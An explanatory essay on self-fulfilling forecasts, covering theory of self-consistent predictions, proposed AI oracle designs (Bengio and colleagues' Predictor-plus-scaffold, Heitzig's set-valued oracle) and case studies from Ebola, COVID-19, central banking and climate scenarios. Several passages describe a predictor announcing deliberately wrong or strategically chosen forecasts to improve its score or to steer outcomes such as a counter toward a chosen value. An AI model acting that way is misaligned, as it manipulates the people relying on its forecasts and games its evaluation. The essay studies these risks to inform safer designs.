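*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions critics who think continuous reactions are rare in social life. The criticism is strongest for a single decision maker with a yes-or-no choice. A large crowd can react almost continuously even if each member faces such a choice, because people switch at different points. But a market may still have no statistically correct public forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that this can happen even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

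### What the forecaster has to know

To work out a self-consistent forecast, a forecaster has to know how people will react. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes how far they will believe the forecast. If the town with the adjustable barrier gives the forecast only half as much weight, the baseline stays at 0.4, but g(p) becomes 0.4 − 0.25p and the self-consistent forecast rises from 0.267 to 0.32. A forecaster who wrongly expects the town to believe the forecast fully will announce 0.267, and the risk will be 0.333.

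Palacio-Vera finds that this demand is weaker in a model where people revise their expectations after each mistake. Some people are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. If there are enough hermits, forecasters who can predict the outcome in private can also predict it in public, even if they don't know how much people believe them. Other people are "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible.

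A forecaster who knows the reaction function may still prefer a number other than the one that stays true. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen even when any change in the forecast changes the outcome by a smaller amount. With the adjustable barrier, announcing 0.267 earns an average squared-error score of −0.196. Announcing 0.325 leads the town to build higher, which lowers the risk to about 0.24. The forecast is then wrong, but the score improves to −0.189 because floods are rarer and easier to predict.

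Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can learn to make valid forecasts by trial and error, without knowing the reaction function or assuming that it is continuous. The method treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, and it uses existing algorithms that stay calibrated even then. The finished forecaster picks at random from the rules that the algorithm used during the game. Its remaining error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds.

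Randomness gets around the jump in the original town's reaction. Suppose the forecaster announces 0.200 a third of the time and 0.201 the rest of the time. The town builds only after hearing 0.201, so the average risk is

(1/3) × 0.4 + (2/3) × 0.1 = 0.2.

These nearly identical forecasts are correct when grouped together, although the risk is 0.4 after one and 0.1 after the other. The forecaster's lottery in effect decides whether the town gets a barrier. The average cost is 26.7, compared with 20 if the town had heard the baseline.

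### Several forecasts that would all come true

In the example of the newspaper and the bank run, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 were all self-consistent, so choosing among them also determines how much danger the bank is in. A correct forecast of p has an average squared-error score of −p(1 − p), which is −0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9. A forecaster who cares only about that score therefore has no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9, even though publishing 0.1 would probably save the bank.

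Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the forecaster has far more freedom. A counter moves one step to the right or left each round, and the chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast lies between ¼ and ¾. Every forecast in this range is correct, so the forecaster can steer the counter without ever making a wrong forecast. A forecaster who wanted the counter to reach 20 could announce ¾ whenever it was below 20 and ¼ whenever it was above. The counter would then drift towards 20 by half a step per round on average.

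A forecast can also be correct and nearly useless. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass every calibration test and still have the largest squared error of any available forecaster. The simplest case is an entirely self-fulfilling event, where g(p) = p for every p. Announcing 0 or 1 makes the outcome certain and gives a perfect score. A forecast of 0.5 is also exactly the right probability, but it turns the event into a coin flip, which nobody can predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, because the data people collect after such a forecast give them no reason to doubt it.

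### Warnings that weaken themselves

A self-consistent forecast has another drawback for a reader who can prevent the event, because it already takes into account the prevention it is supposed to prompt.

Suppose the councillors of several towns disagree about when a barrier is worthwhile. The chance that a town builds rises steadily from 0 at an announced risk of 0.1 to 1 at an announced risk of 0.3. A barrier leaves a risk of 0.1 in every town, and costs are the same as before.

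| Risk without a barrier | Self-consistent forecast | Chance of building | Expected cost | Expected cost after hearing the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 33% | 20 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 60% | 28 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 80% | 34 | 20 |

All three self-consistent forecasts are correct. But the town that would almost certainly flood gets a forecast only slightly higher than the other towns get, and there is a one-in-five chance that it builds nothing.

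The councillors could try to work out the danger from the forecast, but that would change how they react and therefore which forecast is self-consistent. If every endangered town worked out its danger and built a barrier, its risk would be 0.1, and 0.1 would be the only correct forecast for it. A town with a natural risk of 0.1 would get the same forecast, so no town could have worked out its danger from it.

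Central banks can run into the same difficulty. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) consider a central bank guided by the private sector's inflation forecasts. They find that strictly targeting those forecasts is typically inconsistent with a *rational expectations equilibrium*, a state of the economy in which people's expectations are correct on average, given how everyone acts on them. This idea is close to that of a self-consistent forecast, and the economist John Muth built on the 1954 proofs when he developed it.

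For example, suppose a central bank targets 2% inflation, and private forecasters know of a shock that would raise inflation above that. If their forecast revealed the shock, the bank would cancel it and inflation would be 2%, so the correct forecast would always be 2%. But a forecast that is always 2% doesn't reveal the shock, so the bank can't cancel it and inflation rises above 2%.

The central bank could react less strongly, lowering inflation by k points for every point by which the forecast f exceeds the target. Inflation is then 2 + s − k(f − 2), and the self-consistent forecast is

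f = 2 + s/(1 + k).

With k = 9, a shock of one point raises both the forecast and inflation to only 2.1%. But the forecast now moves so little that small errors in it matter a lot. An error of 0.05 points in the published figure would shift inflation by 0.45 points.

Bernanke and Woodford also warn that policies close to strict targeting are likely to have undesirable properties, and that rules based on forecasts can easily allow many equilibria. They conclude that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy. Such a model can show what would happen under each policy, as an action-conditional forecast does.

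In 2010, Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott analysed a similar problem facing company directors and bank supervisors who learn from share prices. If traders expect a troubled bank to be rescued, they pay more for its shares, and the higher price makes it harder for the supervisor to see that the bank needs rescuing.

### Asking what each answer would cause

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, propose a way to ask about a forecast's effects without rewarding the system for choosing them. During training, developers would ask how likely an event would be if the system were to output q, and repeat the question for many values of q. For the original town, the correct answers are 0.4 when q is 0.1 or 0.2, and 0.1 when q is 0.3 or 0.4. Together, the answers give the reaction function.

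Each of these questions has a correct answer even though the town has no self-consistent forecast. Each question also fixes the output, so the system can't improve its score by choosing a more convenient one. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure that the answers are accurate. The town hears only one forecast each year, so that year's outcome tests the answer for only one value of q, just as an outcome tests a conditional forecast only for the action that somebody takes.

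Publishing all the self-consistent answers wouldn't free the developers from choosing one, because people would react to the whole list, while each entry describes what they would do after hearing only that number. When there are several such answers, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing in a way that ignores the consequences, for example by picking the one that commits least about the future. Such a rule can still do great harm. If it selects the most uncertain forecast, the newspaper would announce a 0.6 probability of a bank run, and the true risk would become 0.6, when announcing 0.1 would have made it 0.1.

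### Leaving the choice to code that people can inspect

Bengio and colleagues separate predicting from publishing. Their Predictor, Q, estimates probabilities. A layer of ordinary code, the "scaffold", decides what to release. Write Q̃ for the released prediction. The requirement that a released value q, for event y in context x, should still be the Predictor's estimate after its release then becomes

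q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

If the Predictor's estimates are right, this is the condition g(q) = q. Only the scaffold has to handle this condition. The Predictor estimates what would follow from a given release, and that question has one answer no matter how many self-consistent forecasts there are.

Developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of data so that it isn't rewarded for the effects of its answers. But a later training run may include those effects as ordinary records. Bengio and colleagues also want training to treat two futures alike if they are mirror images and equally likely under the initial assumptions. A predictor with this symmetry couldn't pull the counter towards 20 from both sides, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −20 from the mirrored positions. It could still pull the counter towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues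 admit that the requirement is strong and hard to check from a system's behaviour.

If several forecasts are self-consistent, the scaffold chooses among them using explicit, auditable criteria, which may include safety. For the bank, such criteria could select the forecast of 0.1. The scaffold can also withhold a forecast if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm too much. Somebody still chooses which outcome to bring about, but the code records that choice, so others can find it and object to it.

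If no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold can release one that comes as close as possible, but this is a poor guide for the town. With forecasts rounded to two decimals, the closest is 0.21, which misses the resulting risk of 0.1 by 0.11, and the town happens to build. If the risk without a barrier were 0.25, the closest forecast would be 0.20, only 0.05 from the truth. The town would then build nothing and pay 25 on average, when a barrier would have cut the average cost to 20.

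### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes removing the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. Let C be the reported set, and let f(C) be the probability of the event once people have read C. If C is empty, the oracle has given no answer, so f(∅) is the baseline probability.

Requiring only that f(C) lies in C would not be enough. In Heitzig's startup example, announcing a 0.1 chance of success makes the actual chance 0.1, and announcing 0.9 makes it 0.9. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} would both pass, so the oracle would again have to choose between them. The empty statement that the probability is between 0 and 1 would also always pass.

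Heitzig therefore asks for more. People who read a set may settle on some part of it and act on that part. The set should contain every probability that could result from their doing so, and no others:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition. It can build the set up from nothing:

1. Start with the empty set. The reaction to it is the baseline, so the baseline goes in.
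2. Work out the probability if people read the baseline, and add that.
3. Do the same for every other combination of the numbers found so far.
4. Repeat until nothing new appears.

A larger set gives people more parts to act on, so each step can only add numbers. The Knaster-Tarski theorem therefore guarantees that a smallest set exists, whether or not people's reactions are continuous. The steps may go on forever, but rounding the answers outwards to a fixed number of decimals makes them stop. If the answer has no effect on the event, the set contains only the ordinary forecast.

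The startup has three self-consistent forecasts, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and a baseline of 0.4. The one at 0.8 is unstable, because a slightly lower forecast leads down towards 0.1 and a slightly higher one leads up towards 0.9. A founder who hears 0.4 loses some confidence, and her chance of success falls to 0.31. If she hears 0.31, it falls to 0.23, and repeating this brings it down towards 0.1. Heitzig also assumes that a wide range of answers unsettles her and moves the outcome back towards 0.4.

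The smallest set in this example runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus a few scattered points up to 0.4. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because no chain of reactions starting from the baseline reaches them. Heitzig offers a variant that must include every self-consistent forecast, which here gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. A founder who reads that range ends up with a chance of about 0.41, almost the same as if she had never asked. Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so although the oracle has no choice to make, its designers still have to pick a version.

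The answer is simpler if we also assume that the oracle may report only intervals, that g is continuous, that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, and that people who read a range never react more extremely than they would to some single number within it. Heitzig proves that the smallest answer is then the interval from the baseline to the value people would reach by asking repeatedly, each time after reacting to the last forecast. For a founder whom wide ranges don't unsettle, that interval is from 0.1 to 0.4.

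The interval can depend heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.78, just below the tipping point, it would run from 0.1 to 0.78, while with a baseline of 0.82 it would run from 0.82 to 0.9. Heitzig regards this as correct, because the two starting points lead to different outcomes. But an oracle that slightly misjudged the baseline would give the founder a completely different forecast.

The oracle also has to predict how people react to intervals. If probabilities are given to two decimals, there are 101 possible single forecasts but 5,151 possible intervals, and for each question we can observe how people react to only one of them. Heitzig lists estimating the other reactions as an open problem.

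The theorem doesn't cover the original town, whose reaction jumps and whose risk falls when the forecast rises, but the general construction still works. The first step includes the baseline of 0.4, and the second adds 0.1, the risk once the town has read 0.4. The smallest interval containing both is 0.1 to 0.4. Whatever part of this interval the town acts on, it either builds or doesn't, so the risk is always 0.1 or 0.4 and the interval stops growing.

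A town that puts up its barrier every autumn out of habit gets the same interval. Its baseline is 0.1, but if it read that forecast, it would leave the barrier in storage and the risk would rise to 0.4. The interval is a better warning for this town than the baseline alone, because it includes the risk if the town stops putting the barrier up.

Neither town can tell from the interval what to do. A cautious council looks at the upper end, builds the barrier and faces a risk of 0.1. An optimistic council looks at the lower end, builds nothing and faces a risk of 0.4. The oracle is right in both cases, but the optimistic town pays twice as much. The towns needed an action-conditional forecast, which matches each end of the interval to an action, 0.1 with the barrier and 0.4 without it.

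## What public forecasting bodies have learned

Public bodies that forecast epidemics, inflation and the climate usually state an assumption about policy, often that it won't change, and work out what would follow.

Such a *no-change projection* differs from a no-influence forecast if people would act without a warning. For the town with an even chance of building a barrier unprompted, the no-influence forecast was 0.25, while a projection that assumes no barrier gives 0.4. The projection is more useful for deciding whether to build, but it overestimates how often such towns flood.

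### Ebola in West Africa

By the end of August 2014, West Africa had 3,685 reported Ebola cases. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) used a spreadsheet model to project the epidemic in Liberia and Sierra Leone for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It estimated that without further interventions or changes in behaviour, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. The blog emptywheel (2015) put the actual count at about 21,000 on 11 January.

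The projection showed what would happen without further intervention, not what CDC expected to happen. CDC warned in the same paper that the higher figures would become "very unlikely" as countries carried out their plans to isolate more patients. The trade magazine Infection Control Today noted at the time that the numbers used data from August and left out an American relief effort that was already under way. The assumption of no further intervention was therefore already false when CDC published it. A no-influence forecast would have included that relief effort and whatever villagers were already doing to avoid infection.

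Meltzer and colleagues also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings with a lower risk of transmission by late December. They then estimated the effects of delay. If the effort to move patients into treatment units began on 23 September, new cases would peak at 1,335 a day. Starting a month later would raise the peak to 4,178, and starting two months later would mean 10,184 new cases a day by 20 January, when the projection ended.

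These conditional figures were useful to governments because they compared acting now with acting later. *Ebola in West Africa*, CDC's account of its own role, credits the model with increasing the speed and scale of the international response. The claim is plausible, but CDC built the model, and nobody can observe what would have happened in the autumn of 2014 without the projection.

The gap between 550,000 and 21,000 cases could have come from the response, from people changing their behaviour for other reasons, or from a baseline that was too high, so it can't be read as the number of cases the response prevented. An inflated baseline is hard to rule out because exponential growth is so sensitive to the doubling time. Starting from 8,000 cases on 30 September, there would be about 390,000 by 20 January if cases doubled every 20 days, but about 106,000 if they doubled every 30 days.

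The researchers had checked their model against new reports, and its estimates were about 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone. But those checks covered only about two weeks ahead, when even a poor guess about long-run growth would have caused little error. They acknowledged that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months.

CDC later tried to explain part of the gap between the roughly 23,000 cases projected for Liberia by 31 October and the 6,525 reported. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015) estimated that treatment units alone had prevented 2,244 cases, about a seventh of the difference. Community care, safer burials and other changes might account for much of the rest. However, the paper estimated these effects with the same model as the projection, so it can't independently confirm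 the original baseline. As late as November 2014, *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, 2014) reported that different models gave different answers about whether Liberia's epidemic was slowing.

Other modellers included the response from the start. The model in *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* let the rates of hospital admission and safe burial change over time. Such a forecast is better for planning how many beds the country will need, but less useful for deciding whether to stop building treatment units, because it assumes that efforts to control the epidemic will continue.

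### Half a million deaths in Great Britain

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, known as Report 9. It became famous for its estimate that an unmitigated epidemic would kill 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The estimate assumed no control measures and no spontaneous changes in behaviour, a scenario the report called unlikely.

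Most of Report 9 compared policies. The table gives its main results for Great Britain, assuming that each infected person would infect 2.4 others at the start of the epidemic.

| Policy | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No controls and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: about three months of isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing older people | About 250,000 |
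| Suppression: isolation, household quarantine and distancing for everyone | 85,000–98,000 |
| Suppression with school and university closures as well | 8,700–39,000 |

The suppression figures cover two years and assume that the government would turn general distancing (and any closures) on and off according to the number of new intensive care cases each week. The ranges show how much projected deaths depended on acting early. With all four measures, deaths were lowest if the government acted at 60 new intensive care cases a week and highest if it waited for 400.

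The UK passed 200,000 deaths in 2022, after repeated lockdowns, new variants and a vaccination campaign. No row of the table describes that history, so the final count can neither confirm nor refute the figure of 510,000. People who read that figure as a prediction could wrongly call it a gross exaggeration, and others wrongly credited the lockdown with preventing the difference between it and the actual toll.

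The table also leaves out what people would have done by themselves, although Ferguson and colleagues thought significant spontaneous changes in behavior were highly likely. If frightened people stay at home anyway, a lockdown prevents fewer deaths than the table implies, though the ranking of the policies may well stay the same.

#### What ministers had asked for

An alarming baseline didn't lead to a quick response in the UK. According to the chair's statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, all four UK governments knew that up to 80% of the population could be infected in a reasonable worst case, yet February 2020 was a "lost month".

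The full report from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) suggests that ministers lacked useful conditional forecasts. John Edmunds, one of the government's epidemic modellers, told the Inquiry that his group had been slow to model lockdowns in detail because it wasn't clear that such radical measures were politically acceptable. The modellers had guessed which actions ministers would consider and neglected one that ministers soon took.

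The government's aims were also unclear. Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling group, said the government hadn't told its scientists what it would count as success, openDemocracy reported. In Wales, a scientific adviser who asked about the strategy learned only that it was to reduce harm.

The Inquiry recommends that advisers offer decision makers a range of options and state how confident they are in their conclusions. It also calls on governments to explain their objectives. It generally approved of giving ministers one agreed scientific view, which spared them from choosing between experts. But Mark Woolhouse, another modeller, warned that a single view can leave policymakers with too few options. Offering a range of options would address this without asking ministers to settle scientific disputes.

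GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports later criticism of the Inquiry's own conditional estimate of the effect of locking down a week earlier. Critics pointed out that many people had cut their travel and social contact before the lockdown began on 23 March, which makes the effect of the lockdown date hard to isolate. The article also quotes the Inquiry's finding that ministers had failed to grasp the difference between forecasts and scenario modelling. In February 2026 the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the Inquiry about how it had presented modelling, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports*.

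The claim about an earlier lockdown may be right, but deaths under the later one can't test it directly.

### Scoring projections whose assumptions failed

A forecaster whose assumptions turn out to be false can always blame the assumptions. To test that excuse, we need to split the error into two parts. Let m(a) be the model's projection under the assumed conditions a, let m(c) be what the same model would have projected under the conditions c that actually occurred, and let y be the outcome. Then

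y − m(a) = [y − m(c)] + [m(c) − m(a)].

The first bracket is the model's error and the second is the error due to the assumptions. Suppose a model projects 100 hospital admissions a week if 80% of people get vaccinated, but only 70% do and there are 150 admissions. If the model gives 130 when rerun with 70%, then 20 of the 50 admissions the projection missed were due to the model and the other 30 to the vaccination assumption.

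The split can also expose lucky forecasts. If there had been exactly 100 admissions, the original projection would have looked perfect, even though the model would have been 30 too high under the real conditions. The rerun is a fair test only if the modellers change nothing but the assumptions. If they also adjust the model to fit the outcome, the first bracket shrinks even if the original model was poor.

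Rerunning old models is laborious, and the largest evaluation of epidemic scenarios used a shortcut. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub combined projections from several teams, usually for four scenarios at a time. For example, a round might pair high and low vaccination with a more and a less contagious variant. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, evaluated 14 rounds that the Hub released between February 2021 and November 2022. They selected the projections to score in two steps:

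1. They dropped every week after a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated came to account for more than half of US infections. This removed 79 of the 400 projected weeks.
2. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions were closest to what had happened, or two scenarios if they couldn't tell which was closer.

About 31% of the combinations of scenario and week remained. The assumptions held for an average of 22 weeks before an unexpected variant invalidated them. Omicron made one round out of date before the Hub could release it.

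On the surviving projections, the combined forecast's errors were 39% to 58% lower than those from assuming that cases, hospital admissions and deaths would stay at their current levels, using a score that also penalises wide ranges. The forecast was still overconfident, since ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time did so about 79% of the time, although the typical individual model's ranges did so only about 40% of the time. The Hub was also poor at anticipating new waves, correctly identifying only 24% of the periods in which cases, admissions or deaths were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning.

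If the models were sound, the scenarios closest to reality should also have produced the best projections. That happened in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, a scenario with less realistic assumptions did at least as well, so the Hub's projections were sometimes accurate despite unrealistic assumptions. The models also missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, even though the assumptions about how contagious Delta was turned out to be reasonable. Vaccine protection had faded unexpectedly fast, and people had changed their behaviour during a lull in cases.

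The shortcut has weaknesses. Howerton and colleagues couldn't check the early rounds' assumptions about restrictions because they found no adequate data on how far people complied. Later scenarios included hypothetical variants that could evade immunity, which the researchers treated as valid throughout because no data contradicted them. Vague assumptions are harder to rule out with this kind of test than precise ones. Choosing the best scenario afterwards also gives the Hub an advantage over forecasters who had to commit to a single future.

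People's responses to the projections can also bias the evaluation. Suppose a scenario assumes low vaccination, and its frightening projection leads people to get vaccinated. The scenario then drops out of the evaluation because its assumption did not hold. It remains mainly in places where people ignored the warning, and those places may differ in other ways that affect the model's accuracy.

Accuracy in the selected weeks doesn't show whether the Hub's projections helped anyone decide. Howerton and colleagues point out that someone considering a vaccine campaign needs the difference between the scenarios with and without it. A model that is 1,000 deaths too high in both scenarios still gets that difference exactly right. If a model is accurate for the scenario that happened but wrong for the other one, the evaluation won't reveal the mistake. The Hub's projections did inform the US decision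 in September 2022 to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages, but the evaluation didn't measure whether they estimated the benefit of boosters correctly.

### Interest rates in central bank forecasts

Central banks have a harder version of the same problem, because they forecast inflation and also set the interest rate that influences it. Every inflation forecast needs an assumption about the interest rate the bank will set. *The empirical (ir)relevance of the interest rate assumption for central bank forecasts* (Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, 2013) describes three approaches to making this assumption.

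| Assumed interest rate | Banks using it | Kind of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at its current level | European Central Bank and Sweden's Riksbank until the mid-2000s | No change |
| Follows the path that markets expect | European Central Bank and Bank of Japan in 2013 | Conditional on a path that includes the response outsiders expect |
| Follows the path that the bank expects | Central banks of Norway, Sweden and the United States in 2013 | Includes the bank's own response |

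The constant-rate forecast is the easiest to use as a warning. If it shows inflation at 4% when the target is 2%, the bank probably needs to raise its rate. Anyone who reads the 4% as the bank's prediction will think the bank has given up on its target. A forecast that uses the bank's own expected rate avoids this misunderstanding, but readers may take the expected rate as a promise. The economist Charles Goodhart called the market path "a brilliant compromise" between these difficulties, but using it means the bank publishes a forecast based on a path it may not intend to follow.

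Stating the rate doesn't fully specify the condition either. As Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld note, Jordi Galí showed that different policy rules can produce the same path of interest rates but different forecasts. With the rate at 3%, firms that expect the bank to raise it as soon as inflation picks up will act differently from firms that don't. "If rates stay at 3%" is therefore ambiguous in the same way as "if the town builds a barrier".

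In theory, forecasts based on the bank's own expected rate should be the most accurate and constant-rate forecasts the least. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld tested this with data from the Bank of England, which had published forecasts on both the constant and the market assumption since 1998, and from Brazil's central bank, which had published inflation forecasts on both. Comparing two forecasts made by the same bank at the same time avoids mistaking a difference between countries or periods for an effect of the assumption. Neither bank published forecasts based on its own expected rate, so Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld approximated them for the Bank of England. They found hardly any statistically significant differences in accuracy.

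This doesn't mean that interest rates have no effect on inflation. Suppose other shocks typically cause an error of 1.5 percentage points, and a wrong interest rate assumption typically adds an independent error of 0.3. The combined error is

√(1.5² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.53,

which is only 2% larger. It would take a very long record to detect such a difference, yet 0.3 points of inflation could matter a great deal to a committee choosing a rate. The result does undermine one excuse. If the assumption makes so little difference to accuracy, a central bank can't usually blame it for a large forecasting error.

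#### The Bank of England's forecast of a long recession

In November 2022, when the Bank of England's rate was 3%, its Monetary Policy Report forecast what would happen if the rate rose to about 5.25% in 2023, as markets expected. The economy would shrink until the middle of 2024, and inflation would fall to zero within three years. If the rate stayed at 3%, inflation would be 0.8% after three years. Both inflation figures were well below the 2% target, and the governor said that the rate would probably rise by less than markets expected. Many news reports nevertheless presented the recession, which would have been the longest on record, as what the Bank expected.

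The rate reached 5.25% in August 2023, but the economy shrank for only two quarters, and inflation was still above 3% at the end of 2025. The condition largely came true and the forecast was still wrong, so most of the error must have come from something else, such as the Bank's assumptions about energy prices or its model of the economy. Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) measure how much of the error in forecasts of economic growth comes from assumptions about factors such as exchange rates and world trade.

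The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In his review, published in April 2024, he recommended giving less prominence to the central forecast based on market interest rates and dropping the fan charts that showed its uncertainty. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios instead and use them to explain its decisions. He left open whether it should publish its own expected path for interest rates.

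In May 2025 the Bank published two scenarios beside its main forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. Since November 2025, the minutes of its rate decisions have also included a statement from each committee member. These changes make it easier to see what would lead the committee to change its policy. But the scenarios varied the state of the economy, which the committee can't choose. To decide on a rate, members still need to compare the results of different rates in the same economy.

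### The high-emission climate scenario

Climate projections are conditional forecasts too, as Boeken and colleagues point out. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reports how much the world would warm under several emissions paths, without forecasting which path governments will take.

One of these paths, RCP8.5, caused a long dispute. It describes a future with a large population, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. When researchers developed it around 2011, it was near the top of the range of published no-policy scenarios. Many later studies called it "business as usual", so readers could easily conclude that it was the expected future. They would be wrong for two reasons. A world without climate policy isn't the expected one if governments are likely to adopt some policies, and even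 without any, a scenario near the top of the range isn't the most likely.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that scientists should stop presenting the worst-case emissions scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. RCP8.5 would require coal use to increase fivefold by the end of the century, while existing policies pointed to warming of about 3°C, well below what the scenario implied. The same year, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5. They found that it had matched cumulative carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1% and considered it useful for planning to mid-century.

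Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scenarios had barely begun to diverge. A close match over 15 years is little evidence of how much coal will be used in 2090. By 2021 the IPCC also considered the likelihood of such high emissions low. A high scenario can still be used to check whether a sea wall or a power station would survive a bad outcome. But weighing the sea wall's cost against its likely benefit also requires the probability of that outcome, which the scenario doesn't include.

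The fall in expected emissions is not proof that earlier warnings worked. Subsidies and climate policies, adopted partly in response to those warnings, helped make solar power cheap. But if coal use was never going to grow fivefold, some of the fall only reflects the correction of an implausible baseline. The two explanations imply very different estimates of what additional policies could achieve.

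The climate models themselves are easier to test, because projected warming up to 2040 depends little on which path emissions follow. The IPCC's 2021 report projects warming for 2021–2040 of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels under its lowest emission scenario and 1.6°C under its highest. For 2081–2100, the figures are 1.4°C and 4.4°C.

Hausfather and other researchers judged older projections by how much warming each model produced for a given change in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. This serves the same purpose as rerunning the model with the correct assumptions, and Howerton and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their evaluation. Of 17 projections published since 1970, 10 were consistent with the temperatures that followed, and 14 were consistent after the correction for wrong assumptions.

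The correction matters most for a famous 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues. Their middle scenario projected about 50% too much warming, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many of the industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. Countries had agreed to limit those industrial gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to protect the ozone layer. The fall in emissions was therefore not a response to Hansen's warning, although it helped make that warning look exaggerated.
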